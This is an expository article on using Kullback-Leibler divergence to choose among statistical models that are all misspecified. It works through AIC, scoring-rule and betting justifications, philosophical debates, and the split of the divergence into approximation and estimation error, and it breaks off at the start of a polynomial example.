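# Kullback-Leibler divergence as a criterion for choosing among models when none of them is true

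## The problem of choosing among false models

In statistics, model selection means choosing one of several models to describe or predict data. In the simplest account, one of the candidates is true and the aim is to find it. In much scientific work nobody believes that any candidate is true, so the choice needs another aim. A widely used one is to pick the model closest to the process that generated the data, with closeness measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Roughly, KL divergence is the average loss in predictive accuracy from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

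### Two cases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces this problem when it assesses a chemical. Laboratory studies expose groups of animals to different doses and count how many in each group fall ill. From those counts an assessor estimates a benchmark dose, the dose that produces a fixed response near the low end of what the study could detect. The standard response for reporting is an extra risk of 10%. The benchmark dose can serve as the starting point for judging human exposure. No study tests every dose, so the assessor fits a curve for the chance of illness at each dose and reads the benchmark dose off it. The usual curves, such as the logistic and the Weibull, are general-purpose shapes. According to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), dose-response modelling without a model of the biology is "largely a curve-fitting exercise".

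Nobody thinks that illness follows a Weibull curve exactly, but the assessor has to use some curve, and curves that pass equally near the observed points can imply different benchmark doses. EPA recommends checking the curves with a goodness-of-fit test and a look at the plots, then choosing among them by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which estimates how the models rank in KL divergence. Under the flow chart in *BMDS Dichotomous Models*, which covers EPA's benchmark dose software, the assessor takes the lowest reasonable lower confidence limit when the adequate curves give doses that are far apart. This is a safety measure and doesn't imply that the curve behind the limit is nearest the truth. When the doses are close but no curve is clearly better on AIC, the assessor considers combining them.

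In astronomy, the results can show signs that the models are false. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, modeled the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster as a mixture of k bell-shaped (Gaussian) components. They chose k by AIC, by a related criterion called BIC, and by Bayes' theorem, which gives a probability to each value of k. They repeated this on subsets of 40 to 4,000 galaxies. All three methods favored larger values of k as the sample grew, and at 4,000 galaxies the Bayesian probability was spread over values between 10 and 25.

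If the velocities had come from a mixture of, say, five Gaussians, the Bayesian answer should have settled at five. Choi and colleagues attribute the drift in the number of components to the models being false. The velocities do not follow any small mixture exactly, so a larger sample reveals more of the misfit, and adding a component reduces it. There may be no true number of components here, but the question of how close a mixture of eight comes to the distribution of the velocities still has an answer.

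### Models, the true distribution and log loss

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters. The logistic dose-response model has one distribution for each pair of an intercept and a slope. A mixture of k Gaussians has 3k − 1 parameters: k means, k variances, and k − 1 weights, since the weights must add up to one. A model can also be a single distribution with nothing to estimate. The candidate class is the set of models the analyst is comparing.

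The true distribution, written p0, is the unknown distribution that generates the data. It does not depend on anyone's model, and Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) note in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that some writers call it "nature". But it depends on what the investigator records. In their example, the roll of a fair die is random to anyone who sees only the result, but predictable to someone who knows the die's starting position and every rotation. So p0 is the true distribution of particular measurements given particular inputs, and we can discuss it without settling whether the world is fundamentally random.

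A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters gives p0. George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful" is the usual short statement of the view that models are normally misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that misspecification matters more than the choice of a prior distribution (the probabilities a Bayesian analyst gives to parameter values before seeing data), because the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, while misspecification generally remains.

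Choosing among false models therefore requires a way to score them, and KL divergence is based on log loss. The log loss of a model on an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, or of the probability density if the observation is continuous. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats for an outcome to which the model gave probability 0.5, 2.30 for one at 0.1, and 4.61 for one at 0.01. Many authors use the log score, which is the log loss with the opposite sign, so higher is better.

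### KL divergence

The KL divergence from p0 to a distribution q is

D(p0||q) = Σ p0(x) log [ p0(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x and becomes an integral for continuous quantities. Splitting the logarithm shows what the formula means:

D(p0||q) = (average log loss of q) − (average log loss of p0),

where p0 supplies the outcomes in both averages. KL divergence is thus the average extra log loss from predicting with q instead of with the truth. The second term, the entropy of p0, is usually unknown, but it is the same for every candidate. Whichever model has the lower average log loss on data from p0 also has the smaller divergence, and the gap between two models' average log losses equals the gap between their divergences. Economists use this in practice. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026) compares models of the risks to people's incomes, takes all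 of them to be misspecified, and ranks them by average log score on the ground that the higher-scoring model is closer in KL divergence.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p0 agree. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short proof. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of −log(q/p0) under p0 is at least −log of the average of q/p0. The average of q/p0 is the sum of q over all outcomes, which is 1, and −log 1 is 0. Because the function is strictly convex, equality requires q/p0 to be constant, so q must equal p0. No false model can therefore have a lower average log loss than the truth, although it may have a lower loss on a particular sample.

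The divergence is also not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the true coin is fair and the model has it landing heads every time, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives tails zero probability. If the true coin has two heads and the model is a fair coin, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the model gives probability 1/2 to an outcome that is certain. In model selection the true distribution always comes first, because the average should be weighted by how often each outcome actually happens.

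A coin also gives the smallest useful example of a choice. The true coin is fair, and there are two candidates, both wrong: one gives heads a probability of 0.4, the other 0.7. For the 0.4 model the divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020 nats,

and the same calculation for the 0.7 model gives about 0.087.

| Probability of heads | Average log loss (nats per toss) | KL divergence from the fair coin |
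|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.780 | 0.087 |

The 0.4 model is closer, so the rule selects it. The divergences per toss are small, but they add up over independent tosses. If 100 tosses come up 50 heads and 50 tails, the 0.4 model gives the sequence about 800 times the probability that the 0.7 model does. The true model gives it only about eight times the probability that the 0.4 model does, so 100 tosses would distinguish the two wrong models from each other far more clearly than the better one from the true model.

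According to Stanford's notes, the divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. If a model's mean is off by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125 nats per observation, and if it is off by a whole standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5.

### The closest member of a model

The two coin models had no parameters to estimate. A model with free parameters contains many distributions, and the one with the smallest KL divergence from p0 is called its KL-closest distribution. Statisticians call the corresponding parameter value pseudo-true.

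Suppose buses leave a stop exactly every ten minutes and passengers arrive at random moments, so that waiting times are uniform between zero and ten minutes. An analyst who does not know the timetable models the waits with an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls without ever reaching zero. If the model's mean is m minutes, its average log loss is log m + 5/m, because the true average wait is five minutes. This is smallest at m = 5, where it is 2.609. The true distribution has an average log loss of log 10, or 2.303, so the KL-closest exponential has a divergence of 0.307 nats. An exponential with a mean of ten minutes would have a divergence of 0.5 nats.

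The closest exponential has the correct average wait but gets much else wrong. For example, it gives a probability of about 0.14 to waits of more than ten minutes, which never happen. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't reduce the divergence of 0.307, which is the model's approximation error. With a finite sample there is also some estimation error, because the estimated mean is not quite right.

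The KL-closest distribution matters because ordinary fitting tends toward it. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameter values that give the observed data the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest average log loss. As the sample grows, the average log loss on the data approaches the average under p0, so the estimate converges to the pseudo-true value, as Stanford's notes show under regularity conditions and with a unique minimum. In the bus example, the maximum likelihood estimate of m is the average of the observed waits, which tends to five minutes. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the pseudo-true value as the procedure's actual target when the model is false, "not a consolation prize". That is right as a description of maximum likelihood, but an analyst who cares about the chance of a very long wait might want a different target.

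### Closed, complete and open problems

In their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three ways a list of candidate models can relate to the true model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines them as follows. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidates is the true model, but nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model is not on the list. The analyst has an explicit version of it but uses the candidates because they are easier to compute with or explain. In an M-open problem, the analyst knows the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

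The coin example was M-complete because the true distribution, a fair coin, was known and could be used in calculations. The dose curves and the galaxies are M-open, as is most applied work of this kind. In an M-open problem, nobody can evaluate D(p0||q) because the formula contains p0, which is unknown. But the analyst has a sample from p0, which is enough to estimate each candidate's average log loss and so rank the candidates. *Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) presents Bernardo and Smith's position that assigning each model a probability of being true "does not make sense" outside the M-closed case.

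### From Kullback and Leibler to a working rule

Kullback and Leibler (1951) introduced the divergence in *On information and sufficiency* as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information. Hirotugu Akaike brought it to model selection in 1973, when he proposed judging a fitted model by its expected log score on new data. He pointed out that maximising this expected score is the same as minimising the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one. AIC was his estimate of that divergence, up to a constant that all the candidates share. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) describe AIC as the first model selection criterion to gain wide attention among statisticians.

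In *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, his commentary on Akaike's paper, de Leeuw (2011) recalls that psychologists and others who needed to decide how many factors underlay a set of test scores had traditionally done it by eye or by some rule of thumb. He also thinks that many applied statisticians then took up Akaike's recipe "rather uncritically". One of Akaike's own examples, about how many past values of a series to use in predicting the next one, suggests why some care is needed. Peter Whittle had earlier analysed the same data with a sequence of significance tests and settled on 4, whereas AIC gave 65.

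Anyone who applies the rule to false models has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Whether small KL divergence from the truth is what the model is for.
2. How rich a model the sample can support, given that a richer model can come closer to p0 but has more parameters to estimate.
3. How to estimate the divergence when p0 is unknown and the same data have already served to fit the model.
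4. How large a penalty to charge for that double use of the data.
5. Whether the leading model's advantage over the next one is larger than chance would produce.
6. How to read Bayesian model probabilities when every candidate is false.
7. Whether to use one model at all, or a weighted combination of several.
8. Whether the use in hand, such as setting a safe dose, calls for a different criterion after all.

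## Reasons for taking KL divergence as the target

KL divergence is one of many ways to measure how far a model is from the truth, so choosing it needs a reason. One practical reason is that an analyst can rank models by KL divergence without knowing p0. Other arguments come from coding, betting and the scoring of forecasts, and each has premises that some people will not accept.

### Ranking models without knowing the truth

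The entropy of p0 is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when an analyst compares two models q1 and q2:

D(p0||q1) − D(p0||q2) = E[−log q1(X)] − E[−log q2(X)].

Here X is a new observation from p0 and E is the average over such observations. An analyst can estimate the right-hand side from data not used to fit the models.

The divergences themselves stay unknown. In the coin example, the average losses of 0.714 and 0.780 show that one model is closer to the truth than the other by 0.066 nats per toss, but not that the better model is 0.020 nats from the truth. A ranking of ten models would look the same whether the best of them was nearly perfect or very poor.

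The size of the log loss is also uninformative for continuous data because it depends on the units. The exponential model closest to the uniform bus waits has an average log loss of 2.609 when times are in minutes and 6.704 when they are in seconds, because a density per second is 60 times smaller than a density per minute. The loss of the true distribution rises by the same amount, so the divergence stays at 0.307. An analyst therefore has to score all the candidates on the same variable in the same units. A model of income can't be compared with a model of log income until the analyst converts one of them.

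Other divergences share this cancellation. A scoring rule gives the loss to a forecaster who announces a distribution q when the outcome x occurs. A rule is proper if announcing the true distribution, whatever it is, gives the lowest average loss. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, note that every proper rule has its own entropy and its own divergence, and that the average loss is their sum. For example, the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the rest). Its entropy also cancels when models are compared, so it ranks them by squared distance from the truth. The cancellation therefore makes KL divergence usable, but preferring it to its rivals requires a separate argument.

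### Extra code length

Suppose someone has to send a long series of outcomes as zeros and ones. A good code gives short codewords to common outcomes. Claude Shannon's theory of communication implies that if the outcomes follow q, the ideal codeword for x has −log2 q(x) bits. If the sender uses these codewords when the outcomes follow p0, their average length is the entropy of p0 plus D(p0||q), both in bits. The divergence is the average number of extra bits per outcome that result from designing the code for q instead of p0.

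For example, suppose four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 1.75 bits per outcome. A sender who thinks the outcomes are equally likely will use 2 bits for each, and the extra 0.25 bits is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the uniform one.

The argument assumes that the sender's cost is proportional to message length and that the sender cares about the average over many messages. Few scientists are trying to minimize the cost of sending their data, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a version of the argument without a sender. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/4 gains two bits of information if it rains, because her probability of rain rises fourfold, and about 0.415 bits if it stays dry. McCutcheon argues that a good forecaster wants to have as little as possible left to learn from the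 outcome. Someone who does not think of accuracy as information has no reason to accept this, and will want to know how much a wrong model harms decisions.

### A bettor's growth rate

Gambling supplies such a decision. In 1956 J. L. Kelly considered a gambler who stakes all her money on every race, dividing it among the horses in the same proportions each time. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, write the long-run growth rate of her wealth as

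log c + D(p0||r) − D(p0||b).

Here b is the way she divides her money and r is the set of winning probabilities that the bookmaker's odds imply. The number c depends only on the odds and equals 1 when they are fair. The bettor controls only the last term. She does best by betting in proportion to the true probabilities, and any other division lowers her growth rate by exactly the KL divergence from the true probabilities to b. With fair odds she makes money in the long run only if b is closer to the truth than r is.

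A bookmaker might pay 2 for 1 on either horse in a two-horse race, as if they were evenly matched, even though the favorite wins 75% of the time.

| Bettor's probability for the favorite | KL divergence from the truth (bits) | Growth rate (bits per race) | Effect on her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (true) | 0 | 0.189 | doubles about every 5 races |
| 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.117 | doubles about every 9 races |
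| 0.95 | 0.325 | −0.136 | halves about every 7 races |

The overconfident bettor has picked the right horse and still goes broke, because she loses almost everything whenever the favorite does.

Kelly's result depends on long repetition, on stakes that compound, and on a bettor who wants the fastest growth. Bleuler and colleagues consider other attitudes to risk. If the bettor wants the highest expected return, she should put all her money on the horse with the largest product of odds and winning probability. In the example, the models with 0.60 and 0.95 then lead to the same bet, so the difference in their KL divergences doesn't matter to her. For attitudes to risk between these two, the loss from a wrong bet is a Rényi divergence, one of a family that includes KL divergence, and her best bet is not p0 even when she knows p0. According to the same paper, L. L. Campbell had earlier used a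 similar family of penalties for code lengths. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) shows that a gambler facing finitely many races trades growth against her chance of success, and that Kelly's answer holds only in the limit.

KL divergence is the right measure of the loss from using a wrong model for someone who makes many similar decisions with compounding stakes. An insurer may be close to that position, but someone making a single decision usually isn't.

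### The only local proper score

The scoring-rule argument does not mention money or messages. It has two premises:

1. The rule should be proper, so that a forecaster who knows the truth cannot improve her average score by announcing something else.
2. The rule should be local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

If there are more than two possible outcomes, the log loss is the only loss that is both proper (reporting your true probabilities minimizes your expected loss) and local (the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred), apart from rescaling it or adding a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The divergence that corresponds to the log loss is KL divergence, so anyone who accepts these two requirements is committed to KL divergence as the target.

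McCutcheon gives a short proof, crediting Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), and shows that their assumption of a smooth rule was unnecessary. Let f(x) be the loss when the forecaster gave probability x to the actual outcome. If the rule is proper, her average loss is lowest when she announces the true probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must then leave her average loss unchanged to first order, so p1 f′(p1) = p2 f′(p2). This has to hold for every pair p1 and p2, so x f′(x) is constant and f(x) must be a multiple of log x, plus a constant. With two outcomes the probabilities always add up to one, so the condition only relates f at x to f at 1 − x. Other functions also satisfy it, including the quadratic rule, (1 − x)².

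One reason to accept locality comes from McCutcheon's example, in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. If the die is rolled, Amy thinks the chance of a six is 1/3 and Beatrice thinks it is 1/2. The coin lands heads. The quadratic rule, applied to the three possible results, gives Amy a loss of 0.140 and Beatrice a loss of 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die nobody rolled. The log loss gives them the same score because they gave heads the same probability.

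This is persuasive for the die, but less so when the outcomes have an order. The web page *scoring rules* describes two forecasts of the number of goals in a soccer match. Both give the same probability to the number that occurred, so their log losses are equal, but the second also gives a lot of probability to numbers far from it. Anyone who thinks the second forecast was worse has rejected locality and should use a proper rule that accounts for distance, which has its own divergence.

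Propriety is harder to reject, but it doesn't determine how to rank models that are all false. It guarantees only that the truth would win if it were a candidate. Suppose a river floods in 5% of years, and one model puts the chance at 1% and another at 10%. The quadratic rule ranks the 1% model closer, because it is off by four percentage points rather than five. KL divergence ranks the 10% model closer, at 0.017 nats against 0.041, because the 1% model takes a heavy loss in the years when the river floods. Both criteria come from proper scoring rules, so to choose between them, the analyst has to decide how bad it is to give a small probability to something that happens.

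The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log loss too severe because it is infinite when an event occurs to which the model gave zero probability. He complained that this makes the error "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon replies that the loss is modest for any probability above zero. For example, it is about 40 bits for an event with a probability of one in a trillion. But the severity can be a problem with a fixed family of models. Jewson notes that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the model's tails, can lead to very different inferences.

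### Why the true distribution comes first

D(p0||q) is the average of log(p0/q) over outcomes drawn from the true distribution p0. The data are such outcomes, so an analyst can use them to estimate the part of the divergence that differs between models. The reverse, D(q||p0), is the average of log(q/p0) over outcomes drawn from the model q. Those outcomes are easy to simulate, but the analyst would need to know p0 at each of them, because the term involving p0 no longer cancels when comparing models.

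The two directions also favor different models. Suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of two normals with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and 3. One candidate is a wide normal with the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3.16. The other is a narrow normal that fits the right-hand peak and misses the left.

| Candidate | Divergence with the truth first (nats) | Divergence with the model first (nats) |
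|---|---|---|
| Wide normal over both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow normal on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

With the truth first in the divergence, the narrow model scores very badly because half of all observations fall where it gives almost no probability. With the model first, the wide model scores worse because it puts much of its probability in the gap between the peaks, where observations are rare. Putting the model first is useful for approximating a complicated distribution that the analyst can already evaluate. Putting the truth first is better suited to predicting data because it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to events that occur.

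Selten objected to the asymmetry of KL divergence. He argued that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the wrong one should be equally far from the truth in either case. He showed that this requirement, together with three others, leads to the quadratic rule. McCutcheon replied with an example of two independent events, A with a true probability of 1/4 and B with a true probability of 1/2. One agent gives A a probability of 1/2, the other gives B a probability of 1/4, and the two errors are equal under the quadratic rule. But if each agent also gives the correct probability for the other event and the two events are scored jointly, the first agent's average quadratic loss is 0.750 and the second's is 0.766. Log losses for independent events add, so correct extra forecasts cannot change the comparison, whereas the quadratic rule is symmetric but lacks this additivity.

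### Predictive accuracy and simplicity

Philosophers have used the same target to explain why scientists prefer simple theories. A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit the existing data at least as well as a simpler special case of it, so fit alone favors the complicated curve. Forster and Sober (1994) argued from Akaike's result that the data can help determine the form of the curve, which the traditional view left entirely to simplicity, prior probabilities or background theory.

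One argument for this target makes predictive accuracy the goal. A model is fitted to one set of data and scored by its log-likelihood on a new set from the same source, and its predictive accuracy is the average score over many repetitions. This is Akaike's expected log score, so it ranks models from best to worst in the same order as expected KL divergence. Akaike proved that, in large samples, the log-likelihood of a model's best-fitting member minus the model's number of adjustable parameters is an unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy. If two models fit about equally well, the one with fewer parameters therefore has the higher estimate.

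This argument gives no reason to think the simpler model is more likely to be true. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, considers two large populations of corn plants. A model that gives both populations exactly the same mean height is almost certainly false, and one that lets the means differ is almost certainly true. If the sample means are 62 and 64 inches, the first model predicts 63 for both populations and the second predicts 62 and 64. The false model can still predict the heights of new plants better, because it estimates one mean from all the plants, while the true model estimates each of its two means from half of them. If heights have a standard deviation of five inches and each sample has 50 plants, the false model predicts better on average whenever the true difference is less than an inch.

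Sober's slogan is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". On his account, a model is a family of curves that serves as a tool for prediction, while a fitted curve can be closer to or further from the truth, as measured by KL divergence. He adds that Akaike's theorem depends on empirical assumptions, mainly that new data will come from the same process as the old.

In *Sober as a Judge*, Gordon Belot doubts that AIC's success shows that simplicity matters. Belot points out that cross-validation, which leaves out each data point in turn and predicts it from the rest, selects the same models as AIC in large samples for a wide class of problems, even though it never counts parameters. If AIC's success shows that simplicity is relevant, Belot argues, then cross-validation's success shows equally well that simplicity is irrelevant. This is a good objection to drawing a general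 lesson about simplicity, but it doesn't count against taking KL divergence as the target, since both methods estimate predictive accuracy.

### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober raised a difficulty for their own argument. Suppose the candidates are polynomials of degree three or less. The cubic model has four adjustable parameters, so its best-fitting curve is penalized by four units of log-likelihood. A new model containing only that curve, with its coefficients fixed at the fitted values, has no adjustable parameters and therefore no penalty. No candidate can fit better, so the new model always gets the best score, and the preference for simplicity disappears.

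The new model makes the same predictions as the fitted cubic, so the two curves have the same KL divergence from the truth, and fresh data would give them the same log loss. The error is in the estimate. Forster and Sober explained this with a kitchen scale whose reading is raised by ten kilograms if a coin lands heads and lowered by ten if it lands tails. The reading is right on average, but anyone who has seen the coin land heads knows that it is too high. In the same way, they argued, a small model that lies very close to the data is likely to have an inflated score.

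Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this explanation would also count against a simple model that someone proposed before seeing the data and that then fitted very well. They think what matters is how the model came to be a candidate. They simulated ten million data sets of 100 points from a fifth-degree polynomial with noise. When they built the one-member model from each data set, its score overstated its predictive accuracy by 3.9991 units on average, almost exactly the penalty of four that had not been applied to it. They then took a single cubic, fixed in advance, and looked only at the data sets whose best-fitting cubic was close to it. There the overstatement averaged 0.43 units, while the fixed curve's apparent lead over the full cubic family averaged 3.22, so most of that lead was real.

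Their rule is that every candidate needs a reason for inclusion that is independent of the current data. The rule also prevents analysts from adding models without limit, since the best score among many is likely to be a lucky one. In the extreme case, an analyst could enter every possible cubic as a separate model with no parameters, which would bring back the subfamily problem even though no one had consulted the data. The analyst still has to judge what counts as an independent reason, but the rule clearly excludes a curve proposed only because it fits the data.

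### Newton and the planets

Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, accept that Akaike's method is useful but deny that predictive accuracy is all that scientists want from evidence. Their example is Kepler's harmonic law, which states that a planet's period is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2. They also fit a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients, to the periods and distances of the six planets known to Newton. If future data consist of more measurements of the same six planets, the polynomial has the higher predictive accuracy, because the planets do not follow Kepler's law exactly. For instance, the law gives Saturn a period of about 29.54 years, but the actual period is 29.42. However, the polynomial is unreliable at distances where there is no planet.

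Newton had grounds for trusting the law at distances between and beyond those of the planets. He showed that an exponent of 3/2 implies an acceleration toward the sun that falls with the square of the distance. He also showed that an orbit under such a force keeps its orientation, whereas under other powers of distance it slowly turns, so the absence of noticeable turning is a separate measurement of the same exponent. Each planet also yields an estimate of the strength of the sun's pull. Myrvold and Harper convert these estimates to a common distance, seven times the earth's distance from the sun, and the six values run from 0.8055 to 0.8120. The polynomial's coefficients are not measurements of anything. Halley's comet, whose distance from the sun varies far more than any planet's, returned in 1759 as Alexis Clairaut had predicted. Myrvold and Harper argue that astronomers were already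 entitled to dismiss curves like the polynomial before the comet returned, and that predictive accuracy alone could not have justified this.

A defender of the KL target can reply that the example breaks a stated assumption. As Sober says, Akaike's theorem requires new data to come from the same process as the old, including the way the inputs arise. If the question is about comets, p0 should cover the distances comets reach, and the polynomial would be a very bad model relative to that p0. This reply defends the definition of the target but not the method of estimating it, because Newton had no sample from the wider distribution. He needed a reason to think that the same law held at other distances, and the agreement among his measurements gave him one.

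EPA's dose-response curves raise a milder form of the same difficulty. AIC estimates how well each curve would predict a repeat of the study at the doses the laboratory used, but the benchmark dose may lie between two of those doses. If two curves differ mainly in that range, the assessor has to choose between them on biological grounds or allow for both.

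## Splitting the divergence into approximation error and estimation error

A model with free parameters makes no predictions until someone fits it, so an analyst choosing among models has to compare fitted distributions. The KL divergence of a fitted distribution from the truth is the sum of the approximation error and the estimation error. A richer model usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. Only the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, so which false model is best depends on the sample size.

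### The identity

Let pθ be the member of the model with parameter value θ. Let θ* be the pseudo-true value, which gives the KL-closest member, and let θ̂ be the value an analyst estimates from n observations. Adding and subtracting the divergence of the KL-closest member gives

E D(p0||pθ̂) = D(p0||pθ*) + E[ D(p0||pθ̂) − D(p0||pθ*) ],

where E is the average over samples of size n. The first term on the right is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. The identity is exact and holds for any method that picks a member of the model. Neither term can be negative, because no member has a smaller divergence than pθ*. The estimation error is also the average extra log loss on new data from using θ̂ instead of θ*.

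In the bus example, the KL-closest exponential had a mean wait of five minutes and a divergence of 0.307 nats. If one analyst's sample averages six minutes, the fitted exponential has an average log loss of log 6 + 5/6, or 2.625, and its divergence from the true distribution is 0.323. This exceeds the closest exponential's divergence by 0.016. The estimation error is the average of this excess over all the samples the analyst might have drawn.

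The excess of 0.016 is also the KL divergence from the exponential with mean five to the exponential with mean six. This equality holds in every exponential family, including the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, but can fail elsewhere. *MLE convergence speed to information projection of exponential family* (2021) calls the average of this divergence the estimation risk, and expands it to terms of order 1/n² to help judge whether a sample is large enough for a model with a given number of parameters.

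Commenges (2008), in *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood*, calls the two parts misspecification risk and statistical risk. Gruber and colleagues warn that some machine learning writers use "approximation uncertainty" for the part that comes from estimation, the reverse of the usual meaning.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

The estimation error vanishes in large samples only if the fitted distribution approaches the KL-closest member. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives general conditions under which the maximum likelihood fit does so. White credited Berk and Huber with first asking what the estimate from a false model converges to. Berk took a Bayesian approach and mentioned the connection with information theory in passing, and Huber gave very general conditions for convergence to a well-defined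 limit. Jullum and Hjort describe White as among the first to show convergence to the KL-closest member when the true distribution lies outside the model.

Zeevi and Meir, in *Density Estimation Through Convex Combinations of Densities*, list White's assumptions in a slightly simplified form. The main ones for convergence are:

- The observations are independent draws from p0.
- The parameter values lie in a closed and bounded set.
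- A single function with a finite average bounds the size of the log loss for every parameter value. The average log loss on the sample then approaches its expected value at all parameter values together.
- The KL divergence from p0 has a unique minimum, at θ*.

The last assumption can fail in simple cases. Suppose half of all observations fall evenly between −2 and −1 and the other half evenly between 1 and 2. The model is a double exponential distribution with a fixed spread and an adjustable center c, so its log loss is proportional to the distance from the observation to c, plus a constant. The average loss is the same for every c between −1 and 1, because moving the center toward one cluster moves it equally far from the other. With an odd number of observations, the maximum likelihood estimate is the middle observation, which is close to −1 or 1 depending on which cluster has more data.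 The estimate therefore does not converge as the sample grows, although the divergence of the fitted distribution still tends to its minimum.

White also showed that the estimate is approximately normally distributed around θ*, but with a different variance from the one in textbooks. The standard hypothesis tests for parameters rely on the textbook variance, so they are invalid when the model is misspecified. This theory treats one model at a time. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's 1994 book on the subject, Shalizi could not recall the book covering comparisons among models that are all misspecified. To compare them, an analyst needs the size of the estimation error as well as the limit of the estimate.

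### The size of the estimation error

Let ℓ(θ) be the log loss of pθ on one new observation. Two quantities determine the estimation error in large samples:

J = the average second derivative of ℓ at θ*,

K = the variance of the first derivative of ℓ at θ*.

Both the average and the variance are taken under p0. J is the curvature of the expected log loss, so it is large when a small error in θ raises that loss a lot. K is large when observations differ a lot in how far and in which direction they move the estimate. For a model with k parameters, the first derivative is a vector of k numbers, and J and K are k-by-k matrices. The notation follows Hjort's (2017) lecture slides, *Model Selection & Model Averaging*, which call θ* the "least false" parameter.

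The estimation error follows in four steps:

1. Maximum likelihood sets the average first derivative on the sample, g, to zero at θ̂. Near θ*, that derivative is approximately its value at θ* plus J(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −J⁻¹g, with g evaluated at θ*.
2. The first derivative has an average of zero under p0 at θ*, because θ* minimizes the expected loss. Its average over n independent observations therefore has mean zero and variance K/n, and θ̂ has a variance of about J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n.
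3. The expected loss is flat at θ* and curves upward with curvature J, so the excess from using θ̂ is about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*).
4. Averaging this over samples replaces the product of the two deviations with the variance from step 2. The result is

estimation error ≈ tr(J⁻¹K)/2n,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

Statisticians call J⁻¹KJ⁻¹ the sandwich variance because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹. Commenges credits the formula for the expected divergence to a 1986 book by Linhart and Zucchini.

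If the model contains the true distribution, J and K are equal. The reason is that the probabilities in pθ add up to 1 for every θ, and differentiating that fact twice shows that the two quantities agree when pθ itself generates the data. J⁻¹K is then the identity matrix, its trace is k, and the estimation error is

k/2n.

Estimating each parameter from n observations adds 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss per new observation. Fitting ten parameters to 500 observations therefore adds about 0.01 nats.

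A clear difference between estimates of J and K is therefore evidence that a model is false, and White used this to construct tests for misspecification. Agreement is only weak evidence that a model is true. For example, a normal model with an adjustable mean and variance fixed at 1 has J = 1 and K equal to the variance of the data. If the data are uniform over an interval of length √12, their variance is also 1, so J and K agree even though the model is wrong.

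The formula is an approximation for samples that are large compared with the number of parameters. Commenges cites an example by Neyman and Scott (1948) in which this condition fails. If a laboratory measures each of many objects twice and fits a separate mean for each object and a common error variance, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance tends to half the true value as the number of objects grows, because each new object adds a parameter. For penalized maximum likelihood estimates, *Finite sample expansions and risk bounds in high-dimensional SLS models* (2024) replaces the number of parameters with an effective number, also a trace, and proves its results when this effective number is much smaller than the sample size, even if the nominal number is very large.

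### Fitting a step with polynomials

The trade-off is easiest to see in a problem where the truth is known and no candidate contains it. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let

y = sign(x) + noise,

where sign(x) is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The candidates are polynomials in x of degree d, fitted by maximum likelihood, which here is least squares. The analyst knows the noise variance, so a model of degree d has d + 1 parameters. Since a polynomial is continuous and the step is not, every candidate is false.

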